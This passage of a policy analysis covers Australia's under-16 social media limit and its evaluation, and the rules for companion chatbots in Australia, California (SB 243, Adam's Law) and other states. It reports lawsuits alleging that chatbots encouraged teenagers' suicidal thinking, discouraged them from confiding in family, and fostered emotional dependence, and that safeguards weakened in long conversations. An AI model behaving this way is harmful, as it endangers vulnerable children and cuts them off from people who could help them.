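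In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share who said their child had an account fell by about 18 percentage points, from 49.7% to 31.3%, compared with the 10 points that children reported. The surveys covered different ages and weeks, which may explain some of the gap, but parents were also becoming less aware of what their children did. A regulator that asked only parents could have concluded that the limit was nearly twice as effective as it was.

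The fall in parents' awareness could be harmful, because a girl who is not supposed to have an account may be less willing to tell her mother that someone is harassing her on it. eSafety does not know whether children are hiding their use or parents are assuming the law has ended it. The fall appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

The most encouraging results concern what children believe about each other. Fewer thought that most of their peers used social media, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Parents felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These effects are a large part of the case for an age limit, and a trial that asks one teenager to quit cannot produce them. But publicity about a law can change beliefs, and they will probably change back if children see that their friends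 are still online.

Children used messaging and online gaming more often, perhaps because they were moving to other services. However, the first survey took place at the end of the Australian school year and the second a few months into the next, when some children had just started secondary school and many would have messaged more anyway. AI chatbot use did not change significantly, so the surveys do not so far support the fear that children who lose social media will turn to chatbots, though most of these children had not lost it.

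Almost two-thirds of the children said the limit had made no difference to them, and eSafety found little change in wellbeing or offline activities. Later evidence on use is no better. In a study reported in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026), 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media after six months.

### Why the age checks failed

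eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and let them give more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had accounts that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 11% had help from a parent and 7% used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Most children did not need a clever workaround.

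The survey shows that in the first months, companies often did not use age-estimation software at all, or relied on a birthday that a child had typed in. It is weak evidence of how accurate that software is. The 18% is not an error rate for age checks, because it leaves out every child whom a check correctly blocked and includes many whom no platform checked.

In its March report, eSafety described several ways companies weakened their own age checks. Some encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age test anyway, so a wrong result could override a truthful answer. Some let a child repeat the same test until she passed. If a face scan wrongly passed a 15-year-old 10% of the time (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, her chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent because the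 face is the same, though a child can change the lighting or put on make-up. eSafety also found that parents often had difficulty reporting underage accounts.

The Meta settlement partly addresses this problem by setting maximum error rates. Australia's "reasonable steps" test is more flexible, but eSafety has to prove that a company failed to take a step it could reasonably have taken, and a court makes the final decision. The office opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of them by mid-2026. After publishing the three-month results in July, eSafety said it had seen some improvements but still had concerns about all five platforms and was continuing its investigations. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October the responsible minister said the commissioner was preparing her case.

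### Higher penalties and missing evidence

The government responded to the disappointing results at the end of June by proposing to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there were "still too many children on social media". Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026) records that the House passed the bill on July 1.

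Goode and Ben-Yehuda predicted that legislators whose law disappoints them will ask for stiffer penalties, so doubling them is weak evidence of learning. The bill also lets eSafety demand documents from social media companies and others, such as firms that supply age checks, to test what the platforms say. This is better evidence because it addresses a specific difficulty in the investigations. The government was learning how to enforce the limit while leaving open whether the limit was a good idea.

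Critics had raised that question before the law passed. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter arguing that a ban was too blunt an instrument. Research on social media and mental health was inconclusive, and no country had tried a similar national limit. Scamps, an independent member of Parliament, made a related objection in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*, saying that removing children does not fix products that are "unsafe by design" for everyone else.

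Defenders can reply that waiting also does harm, and that some country had to act first to produce evidence about a whole age group. That is a reasonable defence of an experiment, and Australia did set one up properly by collecting a baseline, but it is weaker support for a permanent law that Parliament passed in about a week.

The evaluation also needs a point at which its results can count against the policy. eSafety says that it cannot yet judge the long-term aims because platforms have not removed enough accounts. That is fair after three months, but if eSafety still said so after two years, the policy could never fail, because eSafety could blame the companies for any lack of benefit. If the policy works only when companies carry it out well, their failure to do so should count against it. eSafety could reduce the problem by stating now how far account holding must fall before it expects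 children's wellbeing to improve.

Other governments have acted before the answer is known. Britain announced its own limit in June, before the first evaluation report was out. By then, eSafety's parent survey had found that around seven in ten children with an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok had kept it. The Australian law may yet be changed or struck down. Australia's highest court heard challenges to it in November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), and no ruling is known as of early December.

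### Compulsory questions for four companion apps

On October 16, 2025, eight weeks before the age limit began, eSafety used its power under the 2021 Act to require the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children over the previous three months. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports each company's answers.

None of the four had robust age checks; they relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age. Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to help when a message mentioned self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and did not check everything that users typed and the chatbots produced for illegal or harmful material.

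The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its own orders to chatbot companies five weeks before eSafety did, but is not known to have published any findings. eSafety published its report in March 2026, about five months after questioning the companies, and unlike the FTC it could name each one. eSafety had an easier job, because it questioned four specialised apps while the FTC also questioned Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, but parents in Australia could use the answers while the products still existed.

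The companies made changes after receiving the notices. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chai stopped offering free chats, which will keep out some children who cannot pay but does not establish anyone's age. Nomi promised further age checks. eSafety called these moves positive. The regulator probably deserves much of the credit for Chub AI's departure. Its influence on Character.AI is harder to judge, because the company was also under pressure from American lawsuits.

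eSafety also surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 about chatbots in 2026. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Character.AI had reached 5% of children, and each of the other three apps had reached about 1% or fewer. Among children who had used either kind of chatbot, 22% had talked to one about their feelings or difficulties. That is about 17% of all children, or twice the share who had ever used a companion app. eSafety questioned the apps with some of the most obvious dangers, but many children evidently have personal conversations with general assistants. Inman Grant has acknowledged that the line between the two is blurring.

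### What the codes demand of chatbots

The rules for chatbots are in industry codes on material unsuitable for children. Companies drafted the codes, eSafety registered the relevant ones in September 2025, and they became enforceable on March 9, 2026. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) explains how they work. A provider first assesses the risk that its system will generate restricted material, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that stop its system from producing the material. Companion chatbots must also offer information about crisis and mental health services. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

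These codes avoid the gap in Britain's Online Safety Act because whether they apply depends on what a system can generate, regardless of who created the chatbot character. They also apply to websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, which must require their customers to follow the rules. Fraser and his co-authors prefer this arrangement to the laws in California and New York in one respect, which is that industry contributes its technical knowledge and a regulator can still enforce the result. They accept that working so closely with companies may make the regulator too sympathetic to them.

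The failures of age checks on social media did not shape the codes. eSafety registered the codes three months before the age limit began, and they took effect three weeks before eSafety's first detailed report on the platforms' mistakes. The office had already concluded that a self-declared age was not enough, and it applied this to both social media and chatbots. The codes also rely less on age checks than the social media law does, since the provider of a medium-risk chatbot can block harmful material for everyone instead of checking ages. This is a sensible precaution in light of what happened later.

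Fraser and his co-authors mainly criticised the codes for concentrating on harmful content and doing too little about harmful relationships. A chatbot that tells a lonely boy every night that nobody understands him as well as it does may never produce restricted content. They found that OpenAI's voluntary policy went further, because the company tries to respond to signs that a user is becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. But nobody outside the company can enforce that policy. They recommended an open-ended duty of care for companion chatbots, on top of age checks and limits on content.

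One reply is that a regulator can identify a sexual image or instructions for self-harm much more easily than an unhealthy attachment. Fraser and his co-authors themselves accept that researchers have not established how often true dependence occurs. It was therefore reasonable to start with restricted content, provided officials did not stop there.

### A duty of care that names dependence

The government had been preparing a general duty of care for online services since the review of the 2021 Act. In June 2026, campaigners were also pressing it to extend the under-16 limit to chatbots, according to Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, then proposed an amendment to the duty of care bill, and the government accepted it in October. The new wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot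 Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), covers chatbot behaviour that both imitates emotional closeness and leads a child to rely on the chatbot "in place of human relationships".

Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots. The government restricted how chatbots behave, though it could have copied the social media age limit. By then it knew how many children had kept their social media accounts, so it may have learned from the earlier policy. But the choice may equally reflect children's use of chatbots for homework, and ministers are not known to have cited the evaluation as a reason.

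The wording will be hard to apply. eSafety may have to show that a chatbot has replaced human relationships for a child who may already have been isolated, and a company could argue that a friendly tone is not simulated intimacy. Still, the test addresses the main worry about companions more directly than anything in the British Act or the earlier Australian codes.

Parliament passed the Act on November 25, 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it covers AI chatbot providers as well as social media and games. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that it will replace the industry codes. Companies must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features, and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. They face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue,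 and users can sue them directly. Opposition spokesperson Sarah Henderson objected that the Act rests on "undefined concepts of harm" and threatens free expression. Her objection deserves a serious answer, because vague wording helped to defeat several cyberbullying laws in North America.

The duty of care took about two years to pass and the age limit took about a week, so Australia adopted the simpler and more popular measure first, even though the duty deals more directly with product design. The first powers to take effect, in December, cover apps that create fake nude images and penalties for ignoring removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

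| Indicator | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Yes | The law began with individual abusive posts and now covers addictive design and dependence on chatbots |
| Legislators dropped failed tools | Partly | eSafety no longer accepts self-declared age as sufficient, but Parliament kept the account limit and moved to strengthen its enforcement |
| Drafting answered court losses | Not yet tested | The highest court heard challenges to the age limit in November 2026 |
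| Legislators built in evidence gathering | Yes | The laws provide for regular reviews and compulsory questions to companies, and eSafety began its evaluation before the age limit |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | Yes | Reviews of the 2015 and 2021 Acts led to broader laws, though the first results on the age limit led only to tougher enforcement |
| Rules reached the next technology | Yes | Powers from 2021 covered private companion chatbots, at first mainly for harmful content |
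| Officials measured outcomes | Yes, at an early stage | eSafety is tracking the same children's habits and wellbeing over time, but without a proper comparison group |

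## California: from the Age-Appropriate Design Code to Adam's Law

Critics of Australia's duty of care object that it rests on undefined concepts of harm. Opponents of California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act made a similar objection in federal court, and a judge blocked the law. After passing that act, California passed two laws on companion chatbots, the second of which replaces part of the first. Each time, legislators knew more about what the courts, the governor and the industry would accept.

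### A children's code and the First Amendment

The legislature passed the Design Code unanimously and modelled it on Britain's children's design code. It covered businesses above a certain size whose online services were "likely to be accessed by children" under 18. Before releasing a new service, a company had to write a report on the risks to children and a plan with deadlines for reducing them. The report had to cover eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. Companies also had to estimate users' ages or treat everyone as a child, limit their use of children's data, and avoid "dark patterns", designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely.

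NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. A federal judge blocked the whole Act in September 2023, before it took effect. Eleven months later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of that injunction but kept the risk reports blocked. The court's main reasons in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) were that the reports forced companies to express opinions about what might harm children, and that the duty to reduce the risks made companies act as censors for the state.

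The judges used the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject because the site has profiled her. The company cannot assess that risk without deciding which material is harmful. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the same duty would also cover mental health communities and news about school shootings.

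Because these opinions concern controversial subjects, the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. The judges suggested encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching families to use them, and enforcing existing criminal law. These are weak substitutes because filters depend on an attentive parent and prosecution comes after the injury. But the court also indicated that a disclosure rule might survive if it defined risky data practices and product designs without referring to harmful content. It left open whether a state could make companies report on features that prolong children's use.

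The trial judge blocked the entire Act again in March 2025, in *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025), this time because she thought its definition of a covered business depended on content. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision on March 12, 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had challenged every application of the Act without showing which businesses it covered, and some of them publish no expressive content. The judges also lifted the injunction against the Act's age-estimation provision, partly because a company can avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children.

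The judges kept the injunction against the limits on data use and dark patterns because the wording was too vague. The Act banned uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being and allowed some other uses if they served the "best interests of children". The state offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser, but the judges thought sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were harder cases. A family court can decide what is in one child's best interests after hearing about her life, but a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

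The decision took effect on April 3, according to law firm Wiley's alert *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). California can now enforce the rules on age estimation, private default settings and clear notices, but the risk reports remain blocked, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice called the ruling a "major victory", and Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called it a "huge win". Both had some reason to claim success, since the broad definition survived without the most demanding duties. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argued that legislators could simply delete the vague terms, which newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid.

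California's definition was broad enough to include ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched a few months after the Act passed, but the courts blocked the duty. Britain's duty, by contrast, is in force but does not cover private chatbots.

### Two deaths and a ruling on chatbot speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, took his own life in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She argued that the app was a defectively designed product. The companies replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, as it protects video games and films.

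In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the companies had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. She let Character.AI argue on behalf of its users, who have a right to receive speech. The ruling was therefore narrower than many reports suggested, and it did not bind courts in California. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider whether the output was speech.

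Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, took his own life in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The company's acknowledgment about its safeguards gave legislators a specific technical problem to address, which they had lacked for much of the debate about social media.

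### SB 243 and a veto

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's first companion chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before Raine's death. Raine's case therefore did not inspire the bill, though it could have influenced its passage. The Governor of California (2025) announced on October 13 that he had signed SB 243.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

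From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The office will publish the data. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, more people were using chatbots, or companies had become better at noticing distress. The number is therefore a poor measure of safety, though it could help identify a company that makes almost no referrals despite having millions of users.

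Many campaigners wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign a stricter bill, AB 1064, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* reports that Raine's parents supported it. *California governor signs law to protect kids*, carried by The Answer Detroit, quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, dismissing SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger". It also cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the bills in six months.

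Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the harmful interactions "abhorrent" but wanted an approach that would not effectively ban the technology for young people. His reason had merit, though industry lobbying may also have influenced him. A general chatbot can produce almost any text if a user is persistent enough, so few companies could show that theirs was not foreseeably capable of harm. Their safest course would have been to exclude minors. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

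Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety and civil society groups objected both to the measure and to making such a law outside the legislature (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The two sponsors halted the campaign, but the legislators who wrote Adam's Law built on the measure's framework. OpenAI also took part in the negotiations over the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a change in how the company deals with state regulation.

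### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, after both houses passed it by large majorities. Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* says the law will "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster", an explicit comparison of AI companions with social media. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, differs in important ways from earlier versions and from some descriptions of it.

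The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, a system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. The definition will probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, though it excludes customer service bots and some others. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

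To determine a user's age, a company first requests a signal from the device's operating system or app store under a separate 2025 law, AB 1043. A company that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age even if it ignores it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). This avoids COPPA's actual-knowledge problem. But the signal relies on an age that someone enters when setting up the device, so a teenager who sets up her own phone can still lie.

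From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. A company that tests its chatbot only with public benchmarks must justify doing so. Companies must also publish a policy explaining, in general terms, how they protect children.

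Several default settings will apply to under-18s, and only a parent with a linked account can change them:

- One continuous session can last no more than an hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of one company's companion chatbots.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.

The limits do not stop a child from moving to another company's chatbot. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom a company can leave memory on if it has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures, such as limits on long exchanges. This wording closely matches the problem OpenAI acknowledged after Raine's death and is some of the best evidence that legislators learned from a particular case. The daily limit is harder to connect to evidence from that case, and it also applies when a child uses a companion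 chatbot for homework.

Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from behaving in 14 listed ways towards children. Besides encouraging self-harm, these include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Several of the behaviours come from AB 1064. The new bill drops AB 1064's requirement that companies keep children away from any chatbot that might behave in these ways. This addresses Newsom's objection while preserving much of the old bill's aim.

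Under the crisis rules, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. Padilla's press release describes a requirement to notify a parent, but a company can comply by offering the crisis line alone. However, it must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

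Earlier versions required notifying a parent with a linked account within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm. Under the narrower rule, some parents who could have helped their children will not be notified. But the rule may also keep more children talking, since a teenager who expects a chatbot to report every dark remark could stop confiding in it. Notifying a parent could also put children at greater risk when the danger is at home.

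Companies must keep records of conversations connected with serious self-harm for at least three years, which should help investigators and courts. They must also let outsiders report incidents, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 2028. These measures resemble the harm registries Orben and Matias proposed, but the final law omits an earlier provision that would have let people see other reports.

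Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the Design Code. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis rules, default settings, notices or listed behaviours, but not over a poor risk assessment. Families can recover actual damages and legal costs. The last amendments removed punitive damages.

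The timetable may also leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and because it is not an urgency measure, the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement duties start six months later. SB 243's suicide protocol and annual report continue, but the required three-hour reminders seem likely to lapse until then.

### How the audits became more private

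The bill originally used audits to inform the public. CalMatters (2026) summarizes each version of the bill. Between July 1 and the final votes on August 31, legislators removed the annual public report and then, in the final round of amendments, the automatic filing of full reports with the attorney general.

| | Bill on July 1, 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | Within months of rules that the attorney general had to issue by January 2028 | By January 2029 for existing chatbots |
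| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before a major change that increases risk |
| Companies with revenue under $500 million | Covered | Exempt until 2032 |
| Full audit report | Automatically sent to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general on request, for cause, with redactions |
| Public information | Annual report by the attorney general, from 2028 | Short summary on each company's website |
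| Outside researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No provision for access |

The attorney general will still automatically receive a longer summary of each audit, which the company writes. Both versions of the law's audit clause limit access to the full reports in this way. Which version applies depends on a separate bill about AI auditors.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the earlier bill, calling its obligations too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a trade group, objected to its overlap with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law addresses the last two complaints by deleting SB 243's duties to minors and exempting smaller companies from audits. Its stated reason for keeping audit reports confidential is to protect companies' proprietary information. That concern is legitimate,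 because a detailed audit could show competitors how a chatbot works or show malicious users how to get around its safeguards. But it does not explain why the attorney general should need a specific reason to read a report that the law would keep confidential anyway.

Suppose two companies say that an auditor found their self-harm safeguards adequate, but one auditor examined 50 conversations and the other examined 50,000. Each company's summary must describe its policies, safety measures and any major failures to comply, but not the auditor's methods. The attorney general would have to suspect a problem before obtaining the information most likely to reveal it. Researchers could not compare the companies unless the companies volunteered the details.

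Full audit reports would not have guaranteed that the regulator learned from them, as the FTC's experience with Facebook's early audits showed. But when the FTC rewrote the rules, it could see what those audits had failed to check. California's attorney general may not have full reports unless something has already gone wrong. The exemption also probably covers many specialised companion apps, including some in which Australia's eSafety found few protections, so it may remove audits where they are most needed.

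The dropped public report would have contained trends, compliance rates and recommendations for parents and policymakers. Its first edition might have been thin, because it was due before most companies had to complete an audit. After a few years, though, it could have helped legislators decide whether to change the law and other states decide whether to copy it. Padilla hopes Adam's Law will become a "national blueprint". If other states adopt it, they will have less evidence about its effects than the July version would have given them.

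### Addictive feeds and AB 1709

Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety that day, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. One of them, AB 1709, prohibits social media companies from offering under-16s personalised accounts with addictive features. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, describes it as a ban. But AB 1709 targets product design more than Australia's minimum age does, because Australia restricts accounts on the covered platforms whatever features the accounts have.

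AB 1709 builds on SB 976, an earlier California law that bars companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld SB 976 in September 2025. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, reasoning that a minor's personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

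Legislators therefore had good reason to think that a law about features would do better in court than one about harmful content. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) makes a similar argument, though Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the Design Code. The main objections to AB 1709 are that under-16s may lose useful ways of finding lawful material and that companies must learn users' ages to apply the rule. In its 2024 decision, the Ninth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's warning that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." A court could find that AB 1709 restricts a design, as with SB 976, or that a ban on personalised accounts goes much further than a feed rule that parents can relax.

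The legislature still compels speech in some cases. In 2025, a year after the court blocked the risk reports, it passed AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media. NetChoice sued in October 2026, arguing that the state cannot force a company to act as its "mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Bilyk (2026), in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, also covers the suit. The state may have a defence, because courts are more lenient about warnings that are purely factual and uncontroversial. But the science on social media and mental health is disputed, so a warning about it is harder to call uncontroversial than one about tobacco.

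### Whether the new law answers the old rulings

Adam's Law avoids several of the faults that courts found in the Design Code.

| Problem in the Design Code | Wording in Adam's Law | How far it answers the court |
|---|---|---|
| "Materially detrimental" to any child's well-being | "Severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm to "a reasonable child" | Largely, because minor upsets and unusual sensitivities no longer count |
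| "Best interests of children" | The phrase does not appear | Fully |
| Broad ban on dark patterns | Ban covers only the safety features and controls that the law requires | Largely |
| Reports on children's exposure to harmful content | Assessment of harms from using the company's own chatbot | Partly, because the harms often come from words |

The new standard of harm was already in the bill on March 25, only 13 days after the Ninth Circuit's second ruling. The drafters may have taken it from an earlier proposal or been responding to the trial judge, who had found the old terms vague in 2025. The later narrowing of the dark patterns clause is stronger evidence that legislators were responding to the Ninth Circuit. In April, the bill still banned designs likely to interfere with a child's or parent's choices in general. Under Adam's Law, if a court strikes down one provision, the others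 remain in force.

These changes could also make the law more useful to children. An outside tester can check whether a chatbot claims to have feelings or urges a child to hide a conversation from her parents, whereas there is no simple test for "best interests". Some of the new wording is still vague. A company must prevent praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but readers might disagree about whether a supportive reply to a child who has just failed an exam is excessive or kind.

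The largest uncertainty is whether a chatbot's replies are speech. If they are not, as Judge Conway provisionally assumed, California has wide freedom to regulate them as product features. If they are, most of the 14 rules restrict speech, and a court could apply the strict scrutiny that defeated the risk reports. The state would then have to show that each rule was necessary. It could defend the ban on encouraging self-harm much more easily than the ban on simulated romance with a 17-year-old or a rule against flattery.

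The state can argue that chatbot replies differ from the content at issue in the Design Code case because a company generates them and does not have to judge what other people post. An opponent can answer that a newspaper also writes its own articles, which are fully protected speech. The SB 976 ruling helps the state only a little, since selecting videos for a feed differs from composing sentences. Users' right to receive speech may also matter, even if a language model has no rights.

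Legislators clearly learned how to write a more defensible law, and probably learned something about how chatbots fail. They did not learn from SB 243's results, because they replaced its duties to minors less than a year after those duties began and before companies had to submit any data. The first reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, due from July 2027, should cover a period before the main duties of Adam's Law begin, so they could provide a rough baseline for crisis referrals, but not for children's safety.

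| Indicator | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Yes | The Design Code dealt with data practices and exposure to content. Adam's Law gives companies duties over how their own chatbots treat a child |
| Legislators dropped failed tools | Partly | They replaced AB 1064's near-ban after a veto, not after a trial, and closed the actual knowledge gap, but still rely on declared ages and parental controls |
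| Drafting answered court losses | Yes, in large part | Adam's Law avoids or narrows the terms that judges found vague, but its rules on what chatbots say remain open to challenge |
| Legislators built in evidence gathering | Partly | The law requires risk assessments, incident reports and audits, but amendments removed the public report and researchers' access |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | No | Legislators revised SB 243 before it had produced any data |
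| Rules reached the next technology | Partly | The Design Code's definition is broad enough to cover chatbots, but its most demanding duties remain blocked |
| Officials measured outcomes | No | Companies will count crisis referrals, and no provision requires anyone to measure children's wellbeing before and after |

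## Which tools were copied into chatbot laws, and what was known about them

Many states had passed chatbot laws before Padilla could offer them Adam's Law as a blueprint. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 1, 2026, nine days before Newsom signed Adam's Law. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

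### What the twelve laws share

| Provision | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | All 12 | Some laws require a notice at the start, others repeated notices. Washington also forbids chatbots to tell any user that they are human |
| A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help | All 12 | Several also cover eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises |
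| Extra protection for minors, such as limits on sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) | Most apply when a company knows or should know that a user is a minor |
| Parental controls over privacy settings and screen time | Common among those 10 | Details vary |
| Further steps for users in repeated or severe crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | Only Oregon ties these steps to clinical practice |
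| A duty to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia | Georgia limits the duty to cases where the risk of sexual content justifies it |

Tobey and colleagues found language about clinical practice in only two of the laws. Oregon tells companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how a chatbot should respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. The other laws mostly leave companies to decide what a good protocol contains.

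Legislators could not have chosen among these provisions based on their results in other states. The duties in SB 243, California's first chatbot law, began in January 2026 and will produce no data until mid-2027, but Washington enacted its own law in March 2026. Craig Volden could check whether states imitated children's health insurance programmes that had performed well, but no state had yet measured whether its chatbot law worked.

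Some similarities suggest that drafters borrowed wording. SB 243 and Hawaii's law use almost the same phrase about measuring suicidal thoughts. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harms. That test closely resembles the one in California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed as a near-ban. Connecticut's legislators may have disagreed with him, or the same campaigners may have promoted the idea in both states. Neither state had evidence about how such a rule affects children.

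The laws also differ in ways that simple copying would not produce. Five cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only humanlike systems that sustain a relationship over time. But legislators could judge the tools without another state's chatbot results, because companies and governments had already tried most of them on other technologies.

### Time limits and break reminders

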